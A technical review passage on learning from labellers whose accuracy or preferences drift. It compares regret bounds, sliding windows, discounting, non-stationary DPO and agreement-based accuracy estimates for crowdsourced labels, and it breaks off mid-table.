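Limiting the influence of labels seems to matter in related problems. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study several label sources whose preference probabilities deviate from the correct ones by at most ω in total over K rounds. They show that regret of order ω is unavoidable, and that a method with suitable weights adds only that much to the usual √K. A method that pools all the labels at full weight can have regret of order ω·√K. With K = 10,000 and ω = 50, ignoring constants, regret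 is about 150 with suitable weights and can reach about 5,000 with full weights. Di, He and Gu (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, assume an adversary who can flip preference labels, and also weight the labels, using the learner's uncertainty. These results support keeping old labels but not trusting all of them fully.

### RoSMID in simulation

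Cheng and colleagues tested RoSMID on simulated labellers with d = 5 and T = 100,000, averaging over five random seeds. The options were points in a ball of radius 10, and utility had a single peak of height 50 at a random point on the surface. They varied ρ between 0.5 and 1. To estimate the growth exponent of regret, they measured the slope of the regret curve on logarithmic axes.

For every ρ below 1, the estimated exponent was less than ρ, which is consistent with the upper bound. The gap suggests that the simulated errors were milder than the worst case. The estimates are rough because they used only the last 1% of the rounds, a very short stretch of a logarithmic axis.

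A second experiment withheld ρ from the algorithms. RoSMID performed best, and a method called Sparring came close despite having no theoretical guarantee. In Sparring, two learning programs each propose one option and compete for the labeller's vote. None of these experiments compared RoSMID with a version that used a window or a discount, so they don't show whether forgetting would have helped on an average problem.

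### When the level of error is unknown

RoSMID's step size depends on ρ, which is unknown for any given chemist, so the designer has to choose how much error to guard against. Cheng and colleagues replace the exponent in the step size with a number α between 0.5 and 1 and drop the assumption that errors shrink. They prove that regret still grows more slowly than T as long as the total error grows more slowly than T^((1+α)/2). However, on some problems, regret is at least of order T^α even when the labeller makes no errors. The table gives both quantities for T = 100,000, without constants.

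| α | Total error at which the guarantee fails | Regret possible with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | T^0.75, about 5,600 | T^0.5, about 320 |
| 0.8 | T^0.9, about 32,000 | T^0.8, or 10,000 |
| 0.9 | T^0.95, about 56,000 | T^0.9, about 32,000 |

From the first row to the last, the tolerable error increases tenfold and the possible regret with a perfect labeller increases a hundredfold. In the simulations, regret grew more slowly with α = 0.8 than with α = 0.9 when the errors were small. When the total error grew as T^0.95, regret grew in proportion to T with α = 0.8 but more slowly than T with α = 0.9.

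Every algorithm has some trade-off of this kind. Cheng and colleagues show that if an algorithm's regret without errors is at most c·T^α, then a total error of about √c·T^((1+α)/2) is enough to make its regret grow in proportion to T on some problem. This is because a fast learner soon stops showing options that look poor. If the labeller misjudges those options the few times they come up, the learner has little evidence to correct the mistake. A slower learner keeps testing them, so it takes more errors to mislead it.

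Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the learner knows a limit on the total error. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) still makes this assumption, for errors that an adversary chooses after seeing the learner's action. A cautious designer can assume a high ρ, but this slows learning. With T = 100,000, assuming ρ = 0.75 for a labeller whose true ρ is 0.5 makes the step size about 18 times smaller than necessary.

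### A labeller who learns from what the optimiser shows

In Cheng and colleagues' model, the labeller's errors shrink with time, whatever the optimiser does. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, had earlier studied a user who improves only by trying things. This user does not know their own preferences in advance. In each round, a recommendation service offers two items, and the user picks one using current estimates, tries it and updates those estimates. The service sees only the choice. An inaccurate estimate can persist, because a user who turns down a good item never finds out that it is good.

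In this model the user can estimate an item accurately only after trying similar items. A number γ between 0 and ½ describes how slowly the user learns. When the user has tried many similar items, the error is of order t^(γ−½), which is Cheng and colleagues' limit with ρ = γ + ½.

Yao and colleagues' algorithm, Noise-Robust Active Ellipsoid Search (RAES), keeps a region that should contain the user's true preferences and uses comparisons to cut parts of it away. Before each cut, it calculates whether the user has enough experience to answer reliably. If not, it offers items of a kind the user knows little about and ignores the user's choice. RAES therefore discards labels based on the user's experience with similar items, rather than on the labels' age as a window would. Its regret is at most of order d²·T^(½+γ).

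They could prove a lower bound of only order √T, so a better algorithm for a slow learner might still have existed. Cheng and colleagues' bound of T^ρ equals T^(½+γ), and they conclude that the earlier upper bound is tight in its dependence on T. The match is not quite exact, because RAES's guarantee assumes that the set of items has a smoothly curved boundary, while the hard case in the lower bound uses a box with flat sides. A gap between d² and d also remains.

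*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021), an even earlier paper by the same group, suggests how much a recommendation service's learning can slow when its user is still learning too. In the paper's setting, the user accepts or rejects recommendations and keeps the resulting experience private. To identify the best item with an error probability of at most δ, the service needs a number of interactions proportional to 1/δ, so reducing the risk from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many. The group proves that no method can improve on this rate.

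In the 2022 simulations, RAES had lower regret than three standard algorithms for learning from comparisons, including Sparring. One of the three, a simple gradient method, did reasonably well when the user started with good knowledge of every kind of item, but much worse when the user knew little about some kinds. Yao and colleagues say this is because the method has no way to make the user's answers more accurate. Similarly, if the optimiser settles early on one family of solvents, a chemist who learns from results could get no better at judging the others.

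## Forgetting old labels by window or discount

The argument for forgetting old labels is that averaging more labels reduces noise but not bias. Suppose the laboratory decides that the battery must work at −20 °C, and the chemist now accepts mixtures rich in a certain solvent 30% of the time instead of 80%. An optimiser that averaged 300 labels from before the decision and 100 from after it would estimate the acceptance rate at 67.5%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The 100 recent labels alone would give about 30%, with a standard error of nearly 5 points. If the optimiser kept every label, it would need another 2,600 new ones to come within 5 points of the current rate.

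If conditions keep changing, even that doesn't work, because the new labels go out of date while the optimiser collects them. Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, warn that older information may be "stale and hence misleading", and object that standard optimisers weight it the same as fresh information. Son and colleagues raise the same objection to language model training methods that ignore changes in preferences and so treat them as noise in the labels.

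### How long should a window be?

Take the simplest task, which is to estimate one probability as it stands now. It could be the chance that the chemist accepts a certain kind of mixture, or the chance that a label is correct. The optimiser averages the last W labels. For a probability near one half, the statistical error of that average is about 0.5/√W. If the probability moves by Δ with each new label, a label that is k steps old is off by kΔ. The average age in the window is about W/2, so the drift error is about ΔW/2, and

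total error ≈ 0.5/√W + ΔW/2

The best compromise is where the derivative of the total is zero:

−0.25·W^(−3/2) + Δ/2 = 0, which gives W = (1/(2Δ))^(2/3)

A drift of 0.001 per label moves the probability by 10 percentage points over 100 labels. The best window is then 500^(2/3), or about 63 labels. With a drift of 0.0001, the best window is about 292 labels.

| Window W | Total error, Δ = 0.001 | Total error, Δ = 0.0001 |
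|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 63 | 0.094 | 0.066 |
| 292 | 0.18 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.066 |

Xu and colleagues briefly tried a window of five labels, which is far too short at either rate. Almost all of its error comes from having so few labels, so their trial is weak evidence against windows in general. A window half as long as the best one raises the error by only 11%, and one twice as long raises it by 14%, so the designer only needs to find the best length approximately.

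In general, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the remaining error is proportional to Δ^(1/3). If the drift is ten times slower, the best window is 4.6 times as long and the error falls by a little more than half. The exact length depends on how one combines the two errors. Minimising the expected squared error gives 79 labels instead of 63 for the faster drift, but the scaling is the same.

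The same trade-off applies when the optimiser has to learn a whole rule instead of a single number. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, review the theory for rules that sort items into two classes. With the latest r examples, the statistical error is of order √(ν/r), where ν is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of possible rules is. The drift error is at most of order rΔ. The best r is proportional to ν^(1/3)·Δ^(−2/3), and the resulting error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3), which no method can improve on in the worst case. If ν is eight times as large, the best window is therefore twice as long and the error is still twice as large. An optimiser that has to learn the chemist's opinion of every possible mixture will probably need many more than 63 labels.

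These formulas require the designer to know Δ in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal call that assumption unrealistic and give a way to choose the window from the data instead.

Under steady drift, the best window and the best discount perform equally well, because they have the same average label age when their effective sample sizes match. At Δ = 0.001 the best discount factor is about 0.969, which corresponds to the window of 63 labels.

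After a sudden change in the labeller's accuracy, the discounted average reduces the weight of old labels faster than the window at first, but takes longer to get rid of the last of them. Twenty labels after the change, old labels still make up 68% of the weight in the window but only 53% in the discounted average. After 50 labels both shares are about 20%, and after 63 only the discounted average still contains old labels.

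### Searching for the best point of a changing function

Finding the best mixture is harder than tracking one probability, because the optimiser learns only about the mixtures it tries. Bogunovic and colleagues study this with a function that changes a little in every round:

f_(t+1) = √(1 − ε)·f_t + √ε·g_(t+1)

Here g is a fresh random function of the same kind, and larger values of f are better. If ε = 0, f never changes, and if ε = 1, it is new in every round. The correlation between the values of f at the same point k rounds apart is (1 − ε)^(k/2). With ε = 0.01, this correlation falls to 0.61 after 100 rounds and 0.10 after 460.

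They adapt the usual Gaussian-process rule in two ways. One version discards all its data and restarts every N rounds. The other keeps all its data but uses the factor above to reduce the assumed correlation between an old measurement and the present function. An old measurement then moves the estimate less, and the range around the estimate widens again with time, so the optimiser eventually returns to a point it has not tried for a while.

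In simulations with ε between 0.001 and 0.03, smooth forgetting always did better than restarts, which caused a burst of poor choices after each reset. Bogunovic and colleagues also tested smooth forgetting with wrong values of ε. Overestimating the drift raised regret slowly. Slightly underestimating it did no harm, but larger underestimates raised regret quickly, and assuming no drift gave the worst result in the range they tested. When the drift rate is uncertain, it seems safer to forget somewhat too quickly, at least if the function does change.

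They then used five days of readings from 46 temperature sensors in an office building. The algorithm could read one sensor every ten minutes and tried to pick the warmest. From the first three days they estimated ε = 0.03, which gives a reading from the same time yesterday a correlation of only 11% with the current temperature. On the last two days, smooth forgetting did best, while the optimiser that kept all its data did well for a short time and then became barely better than a random choice. The difference was smaller in a second test, which looked for the fastest-moving traffic on a Californian highway using 84 measurements a day. Smooth forgetting did better on most days, but keeping everything did about as well when the best sensors hardly changed. The short search also left less time for stale data to accumulate.

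Forgetting old labels also has limits. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that when the function keeps changing at a fixed rate ε, any algorithm's cumulative regret after T rounds is at least of order ε·T. This holds even for an algorithm that sees the whole function after every round, because the best point may have moved by the next one. The average regret per round therefore never shrinks to zero, and the useful question is how small it gets when the drift is slow.

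*Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, 2026) improves the guarantee for smooth forgetting. The table compares the new guarantee with earlier ones for very smooth functions in long searches, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Average regret per round | Reduction in ε needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts, 2016 bound | ε^(1/8) | 256-fold |
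| Smooth forgetting, 2016 bound | ε^(1/6) | 64-fold |
| Smooth forgetting, 2026 bound | ε^(1/4) | 16-fold |
| Lower limit for any method | ε | 2-fold |

The gap between the last two rows is still wide, so nobody knows how close smooth forgetting comes to the best possible method in this model. Even with ε = 0.01, the 2026 bound is 0.32, ignoring constant factors, for a function whose standard deviation is at most 1.

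Mandl and Kekkonen also simplify the algorithm. Earlier proofs used a multiplier that widened the ranges of uncertainty as the search went on, so that the optimiser never became overconfident. Mandl and Kekkonen show that the multiplier can stay constant when old data fade, because fading already stops the uncertainty from shrinking to nothing. They add that the relevant drift is between consecutive observations. A chemist's preferences that shift over a month would change a lot between weekly measurements, but hardly at all between labels if the chemist answers hundreds of queries in that month.

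### When the total amount of change is limited

Another line of work limits only the function's total change V over T rounds, so the change can come in a few jumps or many small steps. *Near-Optimal Algorithm for Non-Stationary Kernelized Bandits* (Iwazaki and Takeno, 2024) proves that for very smooth functions, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of T^(2/3)·V^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. *Lower Bounds for Time-Varying Kernelized Bandits* (2024) independently proves the same limit.

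1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of H rounds, and give every block its own function. The functions differ so little, by about 1/√H, that H noisy measurements are barely enough to tell them apart.
2. The optimiser has to start again in every block and loses about √H each time. Over T/H blocks that adds up to T/√H.
3. The changes between blocks add up to about (T/H)·(1/√H). Setting this equal to V gives H = (T/V)^(2/3).
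4. The regret is then T/√H, which equals T^(2/3)·V^(1/3).

The average change per round is Δ = V/T, and the block length is Δ^(−2/3), which scales the same way as the best window for a single probability. With T = 10,000 and V = 10, Δ is 0.001, the blocks are 100 rounds long, and the total regret is about 1,000, or 0.1 per round.

Zhou and Shroff (2021), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, prove a somewhat weaker guarantee for restarts and sliding windows. Leaving out the terms for the complexity of the function, the regret with a window of w rounds is

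w^(3/2)·V + T/√w

The first term is the drift error, which is larger by a factor of √w than the w·V it would be if it grew as it does for a single probability. The second is the statistical error summed over all rounds. The extra √w shortens the recommended window from (T/V)^(2/3) to (T/V)^(1/2) and gives a regret of T^(3/4)·V^(1/4). In the example, the window is about 32 rounds and the regret is about 1,800. If the designer doesn't know V and sets the window to √T, the regret bound worsens to (1 + V)·T^(3/4), which is uninformative in this example because it exceeds T.

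For functions that are linear in a few features, *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) had claimed the better rate for a sliding window of order (T/V)^(2/3). Zhou and Shroff report that later work found a gap in that proof and in the proofs for two similar methods, and that closing the gap leaves all three with the T^(3/4) rate. Forgetting itself doesn't seem to be the cause of the slower rate, because the algorithm that Iwazaki and Takeno propose also restarts at regular intervals, yet it reaches the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors, if V is known in advance. It tests the candidates within a block in random order, which allows a tighter estimate of the error from drift.

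If the function changes at a steady pace, V is Δ·T and the lower limit becomes Δ^(1/3)·T, so regret again grows in proportion to time. *No-Regret Gaussian Process Optimization of Time-Varying Functions* (Mauduit, Berthier and Simonetto, 2025) shows that extra observations can prevent this. In its model, a measurement becomes noisier as it ages, and the added variance is proportional to its age to the power α. A value that wanders at random has α = 1. When α is below 1/3, average regret still shrinks to zero with ordinary feedback.

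For faster change, they let the optimiser measure some of its earlier points again. With α = 1, about T^(3/4)·(ln T)^d extra measurements are enough for average regret to shrink to zero, where d is the number of quantities that define a point, while a number of order √T is too few. The extra measurements become a negligible share of all rounds only when T is very large. With d = 3 and T = 10,000, the logarithmic factor alone is about 780, so the formula gives far more extra measurements than there are rounds. Repeating some old questions might still be sensible in a short search, but this theorem doesn't show that it is.

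### Changing preferences between pairs

The dueling bandit problem is to find the best option from comparisons between pairs. In *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gupta (2021) consider K options whose preference probabilities may change from round to round. In each round, the learner picks two options and sees which one the labeller prefers. The regret for a chosen option is how far the current best option's chance of beating it exceeds 50%, and the round's regret is the average for the two.

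They measure change in two ways. S counts the switches from one set of preferences to another, with the start counting as one. V adds up the largest change in any preference probability from each round to the next. The best achievable regret, apart from logarithms, is of order

√(S·K·T) for S switches

V^(1/3)·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for total variation V

The formula for switches comes from starting afresh after each switch. Without any change, the regret over T rounds is about √(K·T). With S stable periods of equal length, the regret is about √(K·T/S) in each period, which adds up to √(S·K·T). With K = 10 and T = 10,000, the regret is about 320 for one stable period and about 950 for nine. For a gradual change with V = 1, it is about 1,000.

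Their algorithm forgets without a window or a discount. It builds on Sparring, in which two competing programs each keep a weight for every option and raise the weights of the winners. In ordinary Sparring, an option that has lost for a long time has almost no weight left, so it would recover slowly after a switch. Saha and Gupta give every option a small share of the total weight back in each round, which limits how much its past losses can count against it. The algorithm needs to know S to set its learning rate. If S is unknown, the guarantee becomes S·√(K·T), or about 2,800 instead of 950 for the nine periods.

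#### Restarting only when the evidence calls for it

Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, remove the need to know S. Their algorithm looks for changes itself, in four steps.

1. An episode starts with all the options in play, and the algorithm compares random pairs.
2. It eliminates an option when, over some stretch of rounds, another option is ahead of it by more than chance would explain.
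3. At random times it runs replays of various lengths, which bring eliminated options back for a while. A replay can reveal that an option that used to lose now beats the survivors.
4. When no option is left that has avoided elimination, the algorithm discards its record and starts a new episode.

The replays are necessary because an algorithm that compares only the remaining options would never detect that an eliminated option had become the best. Most replays spend rounds on options that are still poor, but the proof shows that a suitable random schedule finds the important changes soon enough without wasting too many rounds.

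The regret is of order √(S*·T) for a fixed number of options, where S* counts only the times when the best option changes. S* can be far smaller than S. Suppose option 1 beats options 2 and 3 with probability 55% throughout, while options 2 and 3 take turns beating each other. The preferences change in every round, so S equals T and the earlier guarantee is useless, but S* is zero because the best option never changes.

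Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, study whether an algorithm can ignore even some changes of the best option, if they are brief or slight. They count a shift as significant only if every option has built up substantial regret at some point since the last significant shift. Until then, at least one option is safe to keep choosing. They prove that no algorithm can exploit this without further assumptions. In their example, a coin toss in each round decides whether option 1 is certain to beat option 3 or certain to lose to it, while option 2 is almost even with both. Option 2 is safe, but every pair comes out at 50% over many rounds, so the comparisons cannot show which option is safe. Every algorithm has a regret of at least T/8 on some version of this problem, even though no significant shift occurs.

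The regret is much lower if every round has a consistent ranking of the options and, for any three options, the advantage of the top one over the bottom one is at least as large as either step between them and no larger than the two steps together. Suk and Agarwal's algorithm then achieves regret of order √(K·L·T) without being given L, the number of significant shifts. The Bradley–Terry model meets these conditions because it derives every preference from a single utility per option and its sigmoid flattens out for large differences. For a labeller who fits that model, an algorithm can therefore decide when to forget old labels without being given how often preferences change.

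### These results are about a moving target

All of these guarantees compare the learner with whatever is best at the moment. In the Gaussian-process results the function itself changes, and in the pairwise results the best option is the one the labeller currently prefers. Neither setting matches a chemist whose accuracy changes while the best electrolyte stays the same.

Suppose the chemist tires and the accuracy coefficient *a* falls from 2 to 0.5. All the preference probabilities move closer to 50%, so both S and V increase. But the chemist still prefers the same mixture to all others, so S* stays at zero and gives no reason to discard any labels.

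If *a* becomes negative, the chemist's favourite is the worst mixture. An algorithm that successfully forgets old labels will then choose that mixture, so its regret will be low by the chemist's current preferences but high by the laboratory's measurements. The case for forgetting is strongest when the labeller's current preference is correct by definition, as when someone chooses a film. Much language model training also treats users' current preferences as correct by definition.

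### Discounting old comparisons of a language model's answers

Son and colleagues apply discounting to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a language model on human comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt x, a response a that the labeller preferred, and a response a′ that the labeller rejected. DPO scores a response by how much more probable the trained model makes it than a fixed reference model does:

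r(x, a) = τ·ln(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x))

Here π and π_ref are the two models' probabilities for the response, and τ is a constant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labeller prefers a with probability S(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)), where S is again the sigmoid. Training adjusts the language model to maximise the probability of the recorded preferences.

The new version lets the true score depend on time, so that a comparison made at time t reflects r(x, a, t). The aim is to fit the preferences at the present time T. The method, non-stationary DPO, minimises

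Σ γ^(T−t−1)·[−ln S(r(x, a) − r(x, a′))]

With γ = 0.95, a comparison that is 50 steps older than the newest has a weight of 0.08, which scales down its effect on the model by the same factor. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. Nothing else in the training changes, so discounting adds almost no computation.

#### What the theory guarantees

The guarantee covers a simplified language model whose scores are linear in d features. Son and colleagues assume that every time step contributes a similar number of comparisons and that the designer knows a limit B on the total change in the true parameters. They set γ = 1 − √(B/(d·T)). The expected shortfall of the trained model, judged by present preferences, is then of order

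d·B^(1/2)·n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons. Standard methods for fixed preferences reach n^(−1/2). For a fixed B, halving the shortfall therefore takes sixteen times as many comparisons instead of four.

The bound is useful only if B, the total change in preferences, grows more slowly than √n. If preferences change at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to n, so the bound increases with more data and guarantees nothing. For steady change, the simple window calculation is more favourable because it gives a constant error of order Δ^(1/3), but it applies to a single probability, not a language model.

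#### Sudden and gradual switches

Son and colleagues tested only simulated drift, in which the preferences changed while the labellers' accuracy stayed the same.

The first experiment used a small artificial problem with 100 time steps and 20 comparisons per step. The true preferences were constant for the first third of the steps, rotated gradually during the second and were constant again in the last. Ordinary DPO did worst at predicting the final preferences. The discounted version stayed above 80% accuracy for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97. The theoretical formula would give a γ of about 0.94, which is inside that range.

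The sliding window was more sensitive to its length than the discount was to its setting. The best window, 33 steps, covered only the final stable period. It matched the discount's accuracy but needed more training. A 10-step window reached about the same accuracy even more slowly, and longer windows did worse because they included conflicting comparisons. These results favour discounting when the designer doesn't know when the change happened, although the problem was easy and had plenty of data.

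The larger experiments trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small model from 2023. To simulate a sudden switch, Son and colleagues spread 10,000 comparisons at random over 100 time steps. The labels came from two reward models, which are programs that judge responses in place of people. PairRM labelled the comparisons before the switch, and ArmoRM labelled those after it and the test set. The switch came at step 51, 66 or 81, and the discount factor was 0.95. The weights in the table follow from these settings.

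| Switch at step | Share of comparisons with new labels | Share of weight on new labels, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

Son and colleagues also varied the share of comparisons on which the two reward models disagree, from 50% to 100%. When the models disagree on every comparison and the switch comes at step 81, ordinary DPO trains on four outdated labels for every current one and mostly learns the old preferences. The discount gives the current labels most of the weight. Discounted DPO stayed above 50% accuracy in every setting, and it beat methods without a discount by up to about 20 percentage points when the disagreement was strong and the switch came late. When the reward models disagreed on no more than 70% of comparisons, discounted and ordinary DPO did about equally well.

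In another experiment, with 15,000 comparisons, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. The discounted version again beat ordinary DPO, and its lead was larger when the switch was more recent. However, the experiment used the actual time of the switch to calculate γ. For a switch at step 81, the formula gives γ = 0.76, which leaves less than 1% of the weight on outdated labels. A designer with real data would not know when the switch happened, so this result is probably too optimistic.

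They tested gradual change by mixing the two rewards in shifting proportions between steps 33 and 66. The discounted version was ahead by more than 10 percentage points, a margin that depended on γ. They also used survey questions on global issues and gradually moved the answers from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with the discount and about 55% without it.

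Son and colleagues added the time step to each prompt so that the model could in principle learn how preferences had changed, but it performed about the same as ordinary DPO. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes giving a model some recent examples of a person's choices and letting it infer their current preferences without retraining. The paper also uses the person's response times, because choices alone don't determine preferences.

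#### No drift, and no visible loss

Son and colleagues also trained on data in which the preferences never changed. The discounted version matched ordinary DPO, and they conclude that discounting is safe to use even when nobody knows whether preferences have drifted.

This is the most important result for anyone deciding whether to forget by default, but it is easy to read too much into it. With γ = 0.95 per time step and 100 comparisons per step, the discount leaves an effective sample of about 3,900 out of 10,000. If the error still fell with the square root of the sample size, the discount would have made it 60% higher. No such difference appeared, which suggests that the model had already learned most of what it could from a few thousand comparisons. A chemist may give only 200 labels in all, and a discount of 0.95 per label would leave the optimiser with the equivalent of 39.

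## Choosing the window from the labellers' agreement

An optimiser would lose fewer labels if it shortened its window only after a labeller had changed. Measurements could show when a labeller changes, but they are slow. When several labellers judge the same items, Mazzetto and colleagues avoid these measurements by estimating each labeller's current accuracy from how often the labellers agree. Their method needs no correct answers and no advance knowledge of how fast the accuracies drift.

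This method uses the window only to select which past votes to include when estimating the labellers' accuracy. Each item's label comes from the votes on that item, with more weight for labellers who currently seem more accurate, so labels from earlier items can stay in use.

### Accuracy from agreement alone

Write "accept" as +1 and "reject" as −1. The product of two labellers' votes is then +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Suppose labeller 1 is right with probability p₁, labeller 2 is right with probability p₂, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected product is

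p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) − p₁(1 − p₂) − p₂(1 − p₁) = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 is the labeller's reliability. It is 1 for a perfect labeller, 0 for one who guesses, and negative for one who is usually wrong. The optimiser can estimate the expected product by averaging over past items. Three labellers form three pairs, which gives three equations for the three unknown reliabilities.

Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, so the reliabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The expected product is 0.64 for the two good labellers and 0.16 for each of them paired with the weak one. To recover the first labeller's accuracy, multiply the two products that involve this labeller and divide by the third:

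(0.64 × 0.16)/0.16 = 0.64

The other two reliabilities cancel, which leaves the square of the first, 0.64. The first reliability is therefore 0.8, and the accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. For the weak labeller, the same steps give (0.16 × 0.16)/0.64 = 0.04, so the reliability is 0.2 and the accuracy is 0.6.

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, developed this calculation for labellers whose accuracy doesn't change. When there are more than three labellers, they choose the other two by taking the pair whose product is furthest from zero, and Mazzetto and colleagues do the same. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, instead solve the same equations for every triple and take the mean or median.

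A weak labeller makes the calculation unreliable, because it divides by a small number. With 100 items, the two products of 0.16 could easily come out as 0.20 and 0.12, which would put the first labeller's estimated accuracy at 102%. Mazzetto and colleagues keep their estimates between 10% and 90% to avoid such results. Bonald and Combes prove a guarantee under which replacing the weak labeller in this example with a third labeller of accuracy 0.9 would cut the number of items needed for a given precision by a factor of 16.

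### Doubling the window until the estimates differ

The window rule has four steps, starting with r = 1.

1. Average the vote products of every pair over the latest r items, and again over the latest 2r.
2. If no pair's two averages differ by more than chance allows, double r and compare again.
3. If some pair's averages differ by more, stop and keep the window of r items.
4. Calculate the accuracies from the averages in that window.

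The difference allowed for chance shrinks as the window grows. With three labellers and the settings that Mazzetto and colleagues use in their experiments, it is 3.57/√r for a window of r items, about five times the standard deviation of the difference when no labeller's accuracy has changed. The margin is wide because the guarantee has to cover every pair of labellers and all 20 window lengths, from 1 to 524,288 items, at once.

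The rule doesn't estimate how fast the labellers are changing, and couldn't do so reliably with only one item from each moment. The proof relies on comparing the averages over the shorter and longer windows. If they are close, doubling the window doesn't worsen the guaranteed error. If they are far apart, the accuracies must have changed substantially within the longer window. Any window at least that long could then have a drift error comparable to the shorter window's statistical error, so stopping at the shorter one loses little accuracy.

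The resulting guarantee holds at any given time with a probability that the designer chooses, 90% in the experiments:

error ≤ K · (the smallest value, over all r, of A/√r + 12·D(r))

Here the error is the largest error in any labeller's estimated accuracy, and A is about 3.9 for three labellers. D(r) is the sum, over the latest r items, of the largest change in any labeller's accuracy from one item to the next. The two terms are the statistical error and the drift error. The method therefore does as well as the best window chosen with D known in advance, apart from the factor K. If no labeller's accuracy changes, the window keeps growing and the error keeps shrinking.

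However, K is very large. It is proportional to 1/τ², where ½ + τ is the weakest labeller's accuracy. If that accuracy is 0.6 and the other settings match the experiments, K is about 19,000, and the bound falls below 1 only when the window holds more than five billion items. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the error scales, but not for estimating its size in practice.

### How long a change goes unnoticed

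Suppose the accuracies in the example switch suddenly from 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. Two of the three products change by 0.48. The averages over the shorter and longer windows differ most, by 0.24, when the shorter window contains only new items and the longer one is half old. The threshold of 3.57/√r falls below 0.24 once r is at least 222, so the first window length that can reveal the change is 256. Ignoring random variation, the change is detected about 240 items after the switch. Until then the window may contain thousands of outdated votes, and the newly weak labeller's vote still counts as a strong one.

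The detection delay is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the change in the products, so a change half as large takes about four times as many items to detect. The delay results from having no correct answers to check the votes against and from using a cautious threshold. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms, each of which discards useful votes.

### Earlier and later ways to set the memory

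Two earlier methods for changing labellers need a limit on the drift in advance. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, discount old agreements instead of using a window. They assume that no labeller's accuracy changes by more than σ per item, and they let the share of memory lost with each item grow as σ^(2/3). The error then grows as σ^(1/3), as it does for the best fixed window. In one simulation, the error rates of ten labellers rose and fell between 0% and 50% in a cycle of about 630 items, and the method tracked them well with a discount factor of 0.97.

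Fu and colleagues use a window whose length depends on a limit on how much the data can change from one item to the next. With either method, no single setting works well if long stable periods alternate with rapid change.

In *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimate the latest value of a drifting quantity from one noisy observation per time step, without choosing a window. Their method rewrites the record as an average plus the differences between neighbouring stretches of various lengths. It sets to zero any differences that could be noise, shrinks the others, and rebuilds the latest value. The simplest version matches the guarantee of Mazzetto and Upfal's adaptive window, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. A more elaborate version can follow a steady trend, for which an ordinary window would have to be short.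 That version might suit a labeller who tires gradually, although Baby and colleagues did not test it on labellers' votes.

### Tests on simulated labellers, video and images

Mazzetto and colleagues first simulated three labellers who judged 20,000 items in three blocks of 5,000, 10,000 and 5,000. In each block, two labellers had an accuracy of 0.9 and the third had 0.6, with a different weak labeller each time. The results are averages over ten simulated data sets. The algorithm was not given the block boundaries, but it shortened its window after each change, and its estimates became accurate again. The estimates were worst just after a change because the window took time to shorten. They also fluctuated in the middle of a block because the window sometimes grew long enough to include a few items from the previous block.

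This simulation tests the accuracy estimates but cannot show whether they are useful. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the best weighted vote always gives the same result as a simple majority, whichever labeller is the weak one, so knowing the accuracies cannot improve the final labels.

The more demanding video test was to identify the frames of a broadcast tennis match that show a rally, using votes from six sources. When a source abstained, Mazzetto and colleagues replaced its missing vote with a random one. They ran the original sequence 30 times, then ran it another 30 times with added drift. In these later runs, the identities of the six sources had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being shuffled at each frame, so a reliable source's votes could start to appear under the name of a poor one.

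No fixed window was best throughout. On the original video, long windows did well, probably because a few sources stayed accurate from beginning to end. When the identities were shuffled, long windows did worse, and the adaptive method chose shorter ones. In both versions, the adaptive method was competitive in average accuracy with the best fixed window, which a designer could not have identified without the correct answers. Tests on television commercials and basketball videos gave similar results.

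The shuffling makes this evidence less relevant to human labellers. The estimated weights changed little on the original tennis video, which suggests there was little drift to detect. When the sources did change, they changed abruptly and by design, unlike a person who slowly gets tired.

A third test produced drift by changing the images. Six image classifiers, each trained to detect an attribute such as spots or the colour black, voted on whether a picture belonged to the class "horse or sheep" or the class "giraffe or bobcat". The mix of animals changed every 4,000 images, which changed the classifiers' accuracies. The table gives the share of correct final labels over 20,000 images, averaged over three runs.

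| How the votes were weighted | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Equal weights (majority vote) | 60.6% |
| Window of 16 | 58.2% |
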